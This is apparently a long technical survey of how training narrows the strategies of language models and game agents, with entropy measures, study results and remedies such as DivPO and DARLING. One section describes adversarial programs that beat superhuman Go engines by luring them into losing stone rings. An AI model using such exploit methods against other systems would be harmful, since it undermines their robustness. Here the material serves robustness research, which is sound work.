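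A researcher could try the same approach on the quadratic problem. They would look for "symmetry" in the readout just before a narrowed model starts its solution, then strengthen that representation and see whether the model uses the symmetry argument.

Failing to find the word wouldn't show that the model had lost the ability to make the argument. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes "completing the square", and the representations it picks out account for at most 10 percent of the variation in a model's activations. Anthropic reports that Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked these representations. A model may therefore be able to use a familiar approach that the lens doesn't detect.

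## How to measure the actions and plans of game players and agents

The rules of a board game define the options. A program can list every legal move and, in a small game, work out which moves are best, so researchers can count the good moves that a model never plays. Unlike a single answer, each action also changes the situation for the next one, so a small loss of variety at every turn can add up to a large loss over a whole game.

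### Entropy over moves

Action entropy applies the entropy formula used earlier for groups of answers to a player's moves in one position:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of move a in position s. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, and the effective number of moves is 2 to the power of H.

Suppose X opens a game of tic-tac-toe in the centre. Of O's eight legal replies, the four corners draw and the four edge squares lose against perfect play. A player that chooses each corner equally often has an action entropy of 2 bits, or four effective moves. A player that always takes the top-left corner has an entropy of 0 and plays just as well. Rotating the board turns any corner into any other, so whether always taking the same corner counts as narrower play depends on whether the merging rule treats the corners as one option.

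*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) measured action entropy in Qwen3-8B on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants: a 15-square board, the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and a five-by-five grid on which a player wins by marking the corners of a square. For each game, the researchers sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions, 100 from the fine-tuning data and 100 new. They left out positions where every legal move is optimal. A search program identified the optimal moves, but on the five-by-five grid it looked only four moves ahead, so its labels there are approximate.

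The study compared the original model with versions fine-tuned on two datasets. For each position, one dataset gave only the first optimal move on the search program's list, and the other gave all the optimal moves. Both had the same number of examples, so a position with three optimal moves appeared three times in each, with the same move repeated in the first dataset and a different move each time in the second. For that position, a model that fits its training data perfectly has an entropy of 0 bits if trained on the single-move data and 1.58 bits if trained on the all-moves data.

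The researchers tested each version of the model with and without written reasoning before the move. Entropy was lower with reasoning in 21 of 24 comparisons across the four games, three versions, and trained and new positions. In the other three, the model nearly always played the same move either way. Reasoning narrowed the original model's choices most, but clearly improved its accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning strengthens the model's slight initial preferences among moves, though they didn't test this.

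The eight comparisons within the original model best isolate the effect of reasoning, because the players with and without reasoning had the same parameters. In the other 16, the two players had also been trained on different text. The result contrasts with the Olmo 3 experiment on school mathematics, where suppressing the written reasoning barely changed the variety of final answers.

Fine-tuning on single moves made the model more accurate, especially in positions it had trained on, but with reasoning its moves became almost completely predictable. With reasoning, fine-tuning on all the optimal moves gave similar accuracy in the trained positions and much higher entropy. It also kept more variety in new positions, with competitive accuracy. Without reasoning, the model trained on all the optimal moves was often less accurate.

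### How much entropy a given accuracy allows

A model that learns to avoid bad moves has to lose some entropy. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the highest entropy a player can have at a given accuracy. If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the player chooses an optimal one with probability p, the limit is

h₂(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The formula treats the move as a choice in two stages. The term h₂(p) is the entropy of choosing between a good move and a bad one. The other two terms are the entropy of choosing a particular move within each group, which is highest when the player spreads its choices evenly.

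For O's reply to the centre opening, n is 8 and k is 4. The limit is 3 bits at an accuracy of 0.5, 2.47 bits at 0.9 and 2 bits at 1. A random player must lose 1 bit to become perfect, so any further loss comes from something other than accuracy.

The researchers averaged the limit over positions and compared it with the entropy of four checkpoints from each fine-tuning run. Entropy usually fell sharply in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had risen much. The single-move models ended well below the limit, while the all-moves models stayed closer to it.

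Some of the gap comes from using only eight samples per position. A player that chose evenly among the four corners would have a measured entropy of about 1.68 bits on average, although its true entropy equals the limit of 2 bits. But this bias can't explain entropies close to zero, or most of the difference between models sampled the same way.

The averaged limit may also be too low. Suppose two positions each have five legal moves, with one optimal move in the first and four in the second. A player that moves at random chooses an optimal move half the time on average across the two positions and has an entropy of 2.32 bits in both, but the formula at an accuracy of 0.5 gives only 2 bits for each. If the researchers used one common accuracy for all positions, their curve understates how much variety the models could have kept.

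Decoding doesn't explain the narrowing either. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased entropy over whole games by 0.73 for the original model, but by only 0.09 for the single-move model.

### From moves to whole games

Trajectory entropy applies the same measure to complete games. If P(τ) is the probability of a particular sequence of moves τ, then

H(τ) = −Σ P(τ) log₂ P(τ).

The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Trajectory entropy is therefore the sum of the action entropies at each turn, weighted by how often the game reaches each position:

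H(τ) = Σₜ Σₛ μₜ(s) Hₜ(s),

where μₜ(s) is the probability of being in position s at turn t, and Hₜ(s) is the action entropy of whoever moves there. If the environment is random, as with dice or an unreliable website, its own entropy adds to the total.

Small losses of variety at each turn add up over a game. A player with two equally likely moves at each of ten turns, facing an opponent with fixed replies, can produce 1,024 equally likely games. If the player instead chooses one of the two moves nine times out of ten at every turn, the effective number of games falls to about 26.

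The weights also matter. Suppose a player has two equally likely openings, one leading to forced moves and the other to a choice among four equally likely moves. The trajectory entropy is 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 2 bits. If training makes the player always choose the opening with forced moves, the trajectory entropy drops to 0, even if the player would still vary its moves in the position it no longer reaches. Researchers can't tell whether it would from complete games alone, so they also need to place the player in positions it avoids.

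Sha and colleagues had each version of Qwen3-8B play 200 games against each of four programs, ranging from a random player to the search program. Reasoning mostly lowered trajectory entropy without a matching improvement in playing strength. Models fine-tuned on single moves also played repetitive games, though they were still far from perfect players. Trajectory entropy also depends on how varied the opponent's moves are, so these figures are comparable only because every model faced the same opponents.

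### Attempts and steps in tool use

An agent that searches for information can fail because it had too few attempts or too few steps in each. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, separate the two with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. They estimate it the same way as pass@k, separately for each value of T. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film and then for the director. With T = 1, it can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets.

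The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy with SFT and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, two of which held the evidence. They tested the models on 100 problems of each of three kinds. When the agent had a search tool, it could search up to five times. The table gives the number of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, with the problems gained and lost relative to the original model in brackets.

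| Model | Mathematics, no search | Two independent searches | Second search depends on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 82 | 77 |
| SFT | 89 (+5, −0) | 85 (+5, −2) | 73 (+3, −7) |
| Reinforcement learning | 84 (+3, −3) | 86 (+5, −1) | 81 (+5, −1) |

On the dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved a net four more problems than the original, and the SFT model solved four fewer. The reinforcement learning model was slightly worse than the original on the first attempt, at 33.5 percent against 36.3, and overtook it only with more attempts. In studies of mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning usually does better on the first attempt, and the original overtakes it with more attempts.

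Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, but five gains against one loss is weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. SFT included no training in mathematics, yet it gained five mathematics problems and lost none, so differences of this size can probably arise by chance. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of reinforcement learning solved 78 of the dependent-search problems, just one more than the original model.

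The difference between the two trained models is more convincing. Nine dependent-search problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after SFT. Chance would produce such a split about 2 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the training method, since both models trained on the same questions. But SFT used one scripted solution per question, which always searched for the titles of the two correct paragraphs, while reinforcement learning used the model's own varied attempts. SFT on several different solutions to each question might have preserved more.

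The mathematics result can't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, because the training included no mathematics. It shows only that practice at searching didn't change how many of these problems the model could solve.

The step limit is a less clear-cut measure than the film example suggests. With one search, the original model solved 67 of the 100 dependent-search problems at least once in 64 attempts, so many of them didn't strictly need two. Extra steps could also lower success. On the independent searches, the original model's first-attempt success fell from 31.6 percent with two searches to 18.6 percent with five. The paper's proof that extra steps can't reduce success assumes that an agent ignores steps it doesn't need, but a real agent may keep searching when it should answer.

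In all five dependent-search problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning, the original model had found the first useful paragraph but then repeated the first search, made the second too specific or picked out the wrong name. The researchers' explanation is that training made successful strategies more common without adding many new ones. This explanation fits the data better than their claim that the original model could not solve these problems in any number of attempts, because 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of more than 4 percent.

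### A larger gain from training a search agent

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on training search agents, describes a much larger improvement. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air to write reports from biomedical abstracts and tested it on 65 questions. A grader scored each report by how many of the expected facts it contained. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the average score rose from 66 to 85. The trained model's best score in two attempts was higher, on average, than the original model's best in sixteen.

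Databricks takes this as evidence that the trained model can solve problems the original can't. But the measure, max@k, averages the best graded score on each question rather than counting solved problems. It would rise in the same way if the model just added a few more facts to every report. Sixteen attempts are also few compared with the mathematics studies, where base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

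A second experiment followed individual questions in a harder search task. After training, the model solved 37 percent of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, counting a question as solved if at least one of 16 new attempts succeeded. The researchers had left these questions out of the training data. Some of this improvement could be luck. If the original model had a 3 percent chance of solving each question per attempt, it would solve about 39 percent of them at least once in another 16 attempts. Repeating the test on the original model would show how much of the improvement came from training.

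### Reasoning that no longer depends on the task

An agent's reasoning can vary from one attempt to the next and still have little to do with the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Repeated sampling measures H(Z | X), the variety in the reasoning for a fixed input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much about the input can be inferred from the reasoning.

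Suppose an agent faces four equally common puzzles and has four kinds of reasoning. If it uses a different kind for each puzzle, the total variety is 2 bits, all of which is mutual information between the puzzle and the reasoning. If it picks among the four kinds with equal probability regardless of the puzzle, the total is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is 0. Someone who sampled one puzzle repeatedly would consider the second agent more varied, although it doesn't adapt its reasoning to the puzzle.

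To detect reasoning that ignores its input, Wang and colleagues calculate the probability of a piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. They then check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, such reasoning would pass 1.6 percent of the time.

Most of the experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks. In runs that collapsed, the model's reasoning came to depend less on the input before success fell, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, a measure of this dependence had a modest rank correlation with success (0.39), whereas entropy measures were negatively correlated with success (−0.11 to −0.14).

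Their explanation is that a prompt teaches the model little when all the model's attempts at it earn similar rewards. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus still change the model, in much the same way for every prompt. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on the quarter of prompts with the most varied rewards gave 21.1 percent success, against 11.0 percent for the quarter with the least varied rewards. Measured input dependence was also higher, at 0.95 against 0.73. Another Sokoban experiment fits this explanation less well, because keeping only the best and worst attempts at each prompt raised success from 12.9 to 16.8 percent even though input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

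### Habits formed through memory

An agent's behaviour can narrow even when its parameters stay the same. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents based on Gemini 3 Flash. One started every attempt without memory. The other used Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes notes after each attempt and reads them before the next.

In a five-by-five maze, over 20 attempts of ten steps each, the Reflexion agent settled on a route that reliably earned 40 points. It never found the room worth 80, which the agent without memory sometimes reached. Over 50 attempts at each of three text adventure games, the Reflexion agent in most cases had a higher average score but a lower best score than the agent without memory. Memory made the agent more dependable but reduced its exploration, although one maze and three games are too few to tell how common this is. The best score is also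 a noisy measure because it depends on a single attempt.

Rewriting a prompt can also reduce the variety of a model's play. Sha and colleagues used GEPA, a program that revises a prompt after reviewing earlier attempts, to improve Qwen3-8B's instructions for tic-tac-toe. In 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the model played 96 different games with the original prompt and 6 with the revised one. It played somewhat better after the revision, but still worse than a program that looks one move ahead.

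Researchers who compare an agent before and after training should clear its memory and use the same prompt both times. If the agent's actions become varied again once its memory is cleared, the memory caused the narrowing.

### Comparing plans

The simplest way to compare plans is to treat every distinct sequence of actions as a different plan. Zhai and colleagues did this with search queries, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and surrounding punctuation. In 64 attempts at each dependent-search problem, the original model produced an average of 40.1 distinct sequences, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 45.5, and the SFT model produced 14.7.

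The sharp drop after SFT is hard to dismiss, but the higher counts are a poor measure of how many plans the models have. Rewording a query creates a new sequence even if the agent is looking for the same thing. The samples are also too small to capture all the sequences a model would follow. With 40 distinct sequences in 64 attempts, at least 16 must have appeared only once, so the Good–Turing method estimates that at least a quarter of further attempts would follow a sequence not yet seen.

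Comparing exact sequences also exaggerates differences in order. A customer-support agent might look up an order and then ask the customer a question, or ask first and then look up the order. If neither step affects the other, most people would call these the same plan. Comparing the places an agent visits, as Li and colleagues did in the maze, ignores such differences, but it also hides cases where order matters.

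One compromise is to compare plans by their milestones. Li and colleagues represent an agent's possible plans as a network of milestones, or intermediate goals, with an arrow from one to another only if the agent must achieve the first before the second. In the adventure game Deephome, the agent must dispel a phantom and take a pickaxe before it can restore the city's power. Two runs can count as the same plan if they reach the same milestones and differ only in the order of independent steps. Li and colleagues built these networks to guide agents, not to count plans. Because a language model writes the milestones, a count based on them would need the same checks as one from any other automatic judge.

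A list of milestones can also reveal options that an agent has noticed but never tried. In another game, Pentari, the agent had come across a chest but never deliberately tried to open it. After the researchers' system added opening the chest as a milestone, the average score rose from 28 to 43.

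## What a narrowed model does in unfamiliar situations

A model with one practised approach can do well until it meets a situation where that approach fails. For example, when the quadratic problem changes to finding the smallest value of |x − 3| + 2, only the symmetry argument still works. If the old probabilities carried over, the base model would solve the new problem in 10 percent of attempts, and the model after the reward step would solve it in 0.4 percent.

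Training might instead have concentrated the model on symmetry. A model that used symmetry 85 percent of the time would be just as narrow, but it would solve the new problem far more often than the base model. A narrow model can solve unfamiliar problems if the approach it favors is general, so the number of approaches alone doesn't predict how well it will do on them.

The probabilities with which a model picks each method on familiar problems also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. For example, a model could complete the square on every quadratic and use symmetry on every absolute value problem. Repeatedly sampling its answers to one quadratic wouldn't reveal that it uses symmetry on other problems.

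A fallback also helps only if something prompts the model to use it. Calculus fails visibly on |x − 3| + 2, so a reasoning model can try something else. If the usual approach gives a plausible wrong answer, the model has no such cue.

### A test that isolates breadth

A sound test would train five models from the same checkpoint, using the same quadratic problems and the same number of examples. Four narrow models would each learn a different approach, and one broad model would learn an equal mix of all four. The researcher would then pick checkpoints with equal accuracy on ordinary quadratics and test them on problems where some approaches fail.

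Suppose each model executes its approaches perfectly and doesn't adapt its choice to the new problem. On |x − 3| + 2, the narrow model that learned symmetry always succeeds and the other three narrow models always fail, for an average of 25 percent across the four. The broad model also succeeds in 25 percent of single attempts, so breadth doesn't raise the average chance of success on the first attempt. With ten attempts, the broad model succeeds at least once 94 percent of the time, while the narrow models still average 25 percent. Breadth protects against having practised the wrong approach, but only if the model can try again or recognise which approach fits.

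The test also needs changed problems on which every approach still works, such as quadratics with unfamiliar wording. If the narrow models do worse on these too, they are generally more fragile, and the researcher should subtract that difference. Giving a failing model the first step of the symmetry argument would then show whether it can still complete the argument. Sha and colleagues' two tic-tac-toe datasets, one with a single optimal move per position and one with every optimal move, would suit this design, but their new positions didn't systematically rule out the practised move.

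None of the studies below meets all these conditions, though each tests part of the argument.

### A changed mix of strategies

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them in other fields. They also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training, using 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped matching strategies, without being told which version had written each response.

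After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 0.38 to 0.78). On all six benchmarks, the number of strategies fell and first-attempt accuracy rose. One coding task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two worked through the positions in order of value. After training, all 16 used binary search. Nested loops are slow on long lists, so some of this narrowing may have removed worse options.

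Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7 percent) used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. These strategies aren't necessarily new to the model, because one that the base model uses 10 percent of the time would be missing from 16 responses about 19 percent of the time. A second batch of responses from the base model would show how many such strategies appear by chance.

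Results in other fields were mixed and differed between the two models. The table gives scores in percent before and after the mathematics training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests | programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench | planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
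| IFEval | following checkable instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | spotting false answers | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Success in mathematics therefore didn't predict what would happen elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. For a new problem x′, a strategy z gets support from each training problem xᵢ on which it works:

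support(z) = Σᵢ c(x′, xᵢ) v(z, xᵢ),

where c measures how similar the model's representations of the two problems are, and v is 1 if the strategy works on the training problem and 0 otherwise. They prove that, with a KL penalty close to zero and enough training, all the probability goes to the strategies with the most support. If several tie, they keep their old proportions.

Suppose the training set has 90 quadratics that all four approaches solve and ten cubics that only calculus solves. If |x − 3| + 2 is equally similar to all 100, calculus gets a support of 100 and every other approach gets 90. The trained model would always try calculus on the new problem, and its success rate would drop from 10 percent to zero. If the ten cubics were absolute-value problems instead, symmetry would get the most support and the success rate would rise to 100 percent. The same training method can improve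 or worsen performance on an unfamiliar task, depending on what else is in the training set.

The proof shows that this could happen, but the scores aren't evidence that it did. The researchers counted strategies on six benchmarks where Qwen improved, but not on ToolUse, IFEval or HaluEval, where it got worse. Some of the losses also have simpler explanations. In one ToolUse example, the trained model correctly requested facts about axolotls, then continued with an imaginary conversation and repeated the request, which the grader counted as wrong. The model still had the right option but didn't stop after using it. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half right. Qwen scored 35.8 percent before training, which suggests that many of its responses weren't in the required form.

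One programming problem gives clearer evidence of a suppressed strategy. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about five billion steps, while sorting the list first takes a few million. The base model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list. A version of Qwen trained on both mathematics and coding failed every time because its programs ran too long. Chance can't explain a drop that large, though the researchers picked this example from 377 problems. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts and the trained version succeeded 74 times. Across all 377 problems, the trained version failed to solve 22 that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not. A split at least that uneven would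 occur by chance about 12 percent of the time.

Training can also help a model solve more problems in an unfamiliar task. On BoxNet, a task unrelated to the mathematics training, the share of problems Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Gemma's share rose from 16 to 30 percent, although its first-attempt success fell.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

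Another kind of test changes one detail of a familiar problem so that the habitual answer is wrong. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle in which some animals are permanently infertile. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile", which turned the puzzle into the familiar Fibonacci one. In the classic rabbit version, each new pair starts breeding after a month, so there are 144 pairs in the twelfth month. If all the offspring are permanently infertile, only the first pair breeds and there are 11 pairs.

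The model needs another reading of the question here. More methods wouldn't help, because every correct method for the Fibonacci problem gives 144, and counting solution methods can't show whether the model has another reading. Repeated sampling may not help either, since a majority vote can favour a shared misconception, as happened on TruthfulQA.

In medical diagnosis, too, one detail can rule out the usual explanation. Sudden chest pain often suggests a heart attack, but a large difference in blood pressure between the arms can point to a tear in the aorta, which needs different treatment. *MedEinst* (2026) tests language models on cases with altered evidence of this general kind. Its name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution when another is needed. The study finds that reasoning models are still susceptible to this effect and sorts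 their failures into three groups: missing the key evidence, reasoning too little, and using further reasoning to justify the wrong first diagnosis.

Both studies show that models can follow a familiar pattern even when evidence contradicts it. They are weaker evidence of narrowing, because a base model may have the same habit from reading thousands of ordinary versions of a problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* links the behaviour to training for long written reasoning, but a test of narrowing would also have to show that this training reduced the range of readings or diagnoses the model considers. Several generations of models have appeared since the 2025 study, so these results may not describe current models.

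### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level and learned mainly by playing against itself, is an earlier and more dramatic example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateur players could beat the attacker. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

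The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger until it can no longer save the ring. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72 percent of games. The same strategy worked against several other leading programs. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, such rings rarely occur in human games, but people can learn to create them, and the amateur player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 2022.

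KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its practice games in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table shows how well new ring attacks worked against each repaired program.

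| Repair | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. After nine rounds, the program nearly always beat the attackers it had already faced, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But slightly different rings still beat it, though a human would find them no harder to defend against than the original. A different attack, which tricked the December 2023 version into giving away two stones, won 91 percent of games when that version examined 512 positions per move.

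Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may discourage exploration because a program faces only an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way, but they didn't test this directly. The vision transformer result rules out the convolutional design as a necessary cause.

KataGo could consider every legal move in these games, but it misjudged which groups of stones were safe, so it could still have lost with a policy that spread its probability over more moves. The problem was more likely that it had trained on too narrow a range of positions. The attackers also searched specifically for weaknesses, so their win rates don't measure how often KataGo would fail in an ordinary unfamiliar position.

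### A diverse team of chess players

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether breadth helps in chess. The researchers gave AlphaZero, which also learns by self-play, two small sets of puzzles designed to confuse computers. One of them, the Penrose set, includes fortresses, which are defensive positions that a side with fewer pieces can hold forever. A version of AlphaZero trained with a reduced set-up solved 3.64 percent of the Penrose set and 11.76 percent of the other set. When it could start practice games from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.23 and 76.47 percent. The program could learn to handle these positions, but ordinary self-play hadn't prepared it for them.

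The researchers then trained a team of up to ten players that shared one network. An extra input identified which player the network was controlling. All but one of the players earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the bonus vanished once the two were different enough. The team played as many training games in total as a single AlphaZero, and none of those games started from the puzzle positions.

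The team did better on five puzzle sets. Counting a puzzle as solved whenever any player found the solution gives an upper limit on the team's performance, much like pass@k, because a real team has to choose a move without knowing the answer. The researchers therefore also used rules that picked a player based on the results of each player's search, such as choosing the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. With one such rule, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in ordinary games, an expected score of about 57 percent.

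This comes closer to a sound test than the Go studies, because the single program and the team had the same training budget and faced positions outside their training. But the best team member was already 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero at ordinary chess. Each player also ran its own search, so the team may have benefited from extra computing. The extra computing can't explain why the member without a diversity bonus matched or beat AlphaZero on most puzzle sets by itself. Its advantage may have come from training alongside different players rather than from having a fallback during the puzzle.

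The team also offered fewer alternatives than its number of players suggests. Across 3,233 opening positions, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched with 400 simulations. With 100,000 simulations, they agreed more often, and the average fell to 1.65.

### New environments in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well an agent copes with unfamiliar situations. It consists of game-like environments in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Frontier models scored below 1 percent at launch.

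The score measures success without counting the approaches an agent had available, so it doesn't show whether narrowing caused a failure or is harmless. A model could also fail because it plans badly or misreads the environment. A high score would show that a heavily post-trained model can act in unfamiliar environments, but the model could have succeeded either with one general routine, such as trying an action, guessing the rule and testing the guess, or by switching between many specialised approaches. Differences between models' scores could also have other causes, because models differ in much more than breadth, including size, training data and use of computing power.

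To isolate the effect of narrowing, a researcher would need two versions of one model with equal scores on familiar environments but different numbers of workable plans. The researcher would run both in new environments with the same surrounding software, the same number of actions and no memory of earlier runs. Some environments would block the plan the narrow version normally uses, and others would leave it open. If the broad version did better only where the plan was blocked, its extra plans would be the likely reason.

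## How to preserve, restore or deliberately restrict a model's options

Developers can widen or narrow a model's options when they choose its training data, set its rewards, or prompt the finished model. Most of these methods reduce accuracy somewhat or take extra computing time, and several can raise a diversity score without adding any real options.

### Choosing the training data

A model trained by imitation tends to reproduce the mix of answers in its examples, so the simplest way to preserve options is to include several valid answers to each prompt. Sha and colleagues did this for tic-tac-toe by training on every optimal move. For open-ended questions, developers can collect answers from many people or several teacher models. The extra answers have to be good, because if a tenth of them are wrong, the model learns to be wrong about a tenth of the time.

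In preference tuning, developers can choose pairs of responses that encourage variety. One method, DivPO, uses the most unusual of the high-quality responses to a prompt as the preferred response and the least unusual response as the rejected one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model gave 5.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 4.34 for the DivPO version and 2.08 for a version trained by GRPO for quality alone. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses, the win rate rose from 31.9 percent to 43.5 percent with DivPO and 48.7 percent with GRPO. DivPO therefore kept most of the original model's variety, but its win rate was about five points lower than GRPO's. DivPO and GRPO are also different algorithms, so a comparison with ordinary DPO would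 have helped isolate the effect of the choice of pairs.

Another approach teaches the model to produce different kinds of answer on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit tokens that each trigger a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) exposes a model to several correct modes so that later reinforcement learning starts from a wider range of answers. It reports that this preserved diversity in mathematics and coding, whereas starting from standard supervised fine-tuning led to collapse. Evaluations should check whether the modes differ in approach or only in style.

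### Rewarding rare correct answers

Suppose a model attempts the quadratic problem eight times, completing the square seven times and using symmetry once. All eight solutions are correct and receive a reward of 1. Each reward equals the group's average, so GRPO rates each solution zero.

Li and colleagues propose DARLING, a method that multiplies each attempt's reward by a diversity score, which is the share of the other attempts that a trained classifier labels as different from it. Suppose eight solutions each earn a reward of 1, and seven complete the square while one uses symmetry. Each of the seven differs only from the symmetry solution, so its reward falls to 1/7. The symmetry solution differs from all seven others and keeps its reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.25.

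| Approach | Times found | Ordinary reward | Ordinary rating | Reward with rarity | Rating with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the square | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.143 | −0.107 |
| Symmetry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.750 |

Training now makes symmetry more likely and completing the square less likely. It stops favoring either approach when the model uses each in four of its eight attempts, because every attempt then earns 4/7.

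Multiplying the two scores also prevents a wrong solution from being rewarded for being unusual. If a wrong solution replaced one of the seven common ones, it would score zero however unusual it was. Adding the scores would give it 1, not far below the 1.29 for each of the six remaining common solutions. In practice, Li and colleagues found that adding worked almost as well once they put both scores on the same scale.

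In the DARLING experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. DARLING also leaves out GRPO's usual step of dividing ratings by their standard deviation, which can inflate trivial differences between them. The fairest comparison is therefore with a version of GRPO that leaves out the same step.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
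| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounted for more than half of DARLING's win-rate advantage over GRPO, but on its own it hardly affected variety. The count of distinct answers calls for some caution. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's, so the model may partly have learned what such classifiers treat as different. The competition mathematics results avoid this problem because a program checks the answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING averaged 26.9 percent on pass@1 and 61.0 percent on pass@128, compared with 23.4 and 53.4 percent for GRPO.

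*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs no classifier. A correct attempt gets a bonus of −γ log π, where π is the model's probability for that attempt, so less probable correct solutions get a larger bonus. A wrong attempt gets a penalty of the same form, which is larger for less probable mistakes.

In the simplified theory with a KL penalty, the bonus uses the reference probability as π. At the optimum, the probabilities of correct solutions are proportional to their reference probabilities raised to the power 1 − γ/β. Typicality bias has the opposite effect. If one correct approach is seven times as likely as another under the reference model, the odds fall to about 2.6 to one when γ is half of β, and to even when γ equals β. If γ is larger than β, the approach that was less likely becomes the more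 likely one.

Across several mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. In a longer test, GRPO was 3.8 points behind the base model at 8,192 attempts, while differential smoothing was 1.6 points ahead of it. But differential smoothing was up to half a point behind GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts. The bonus also depends on the probability of the text, so a common approach written in unusual words can receive it too.

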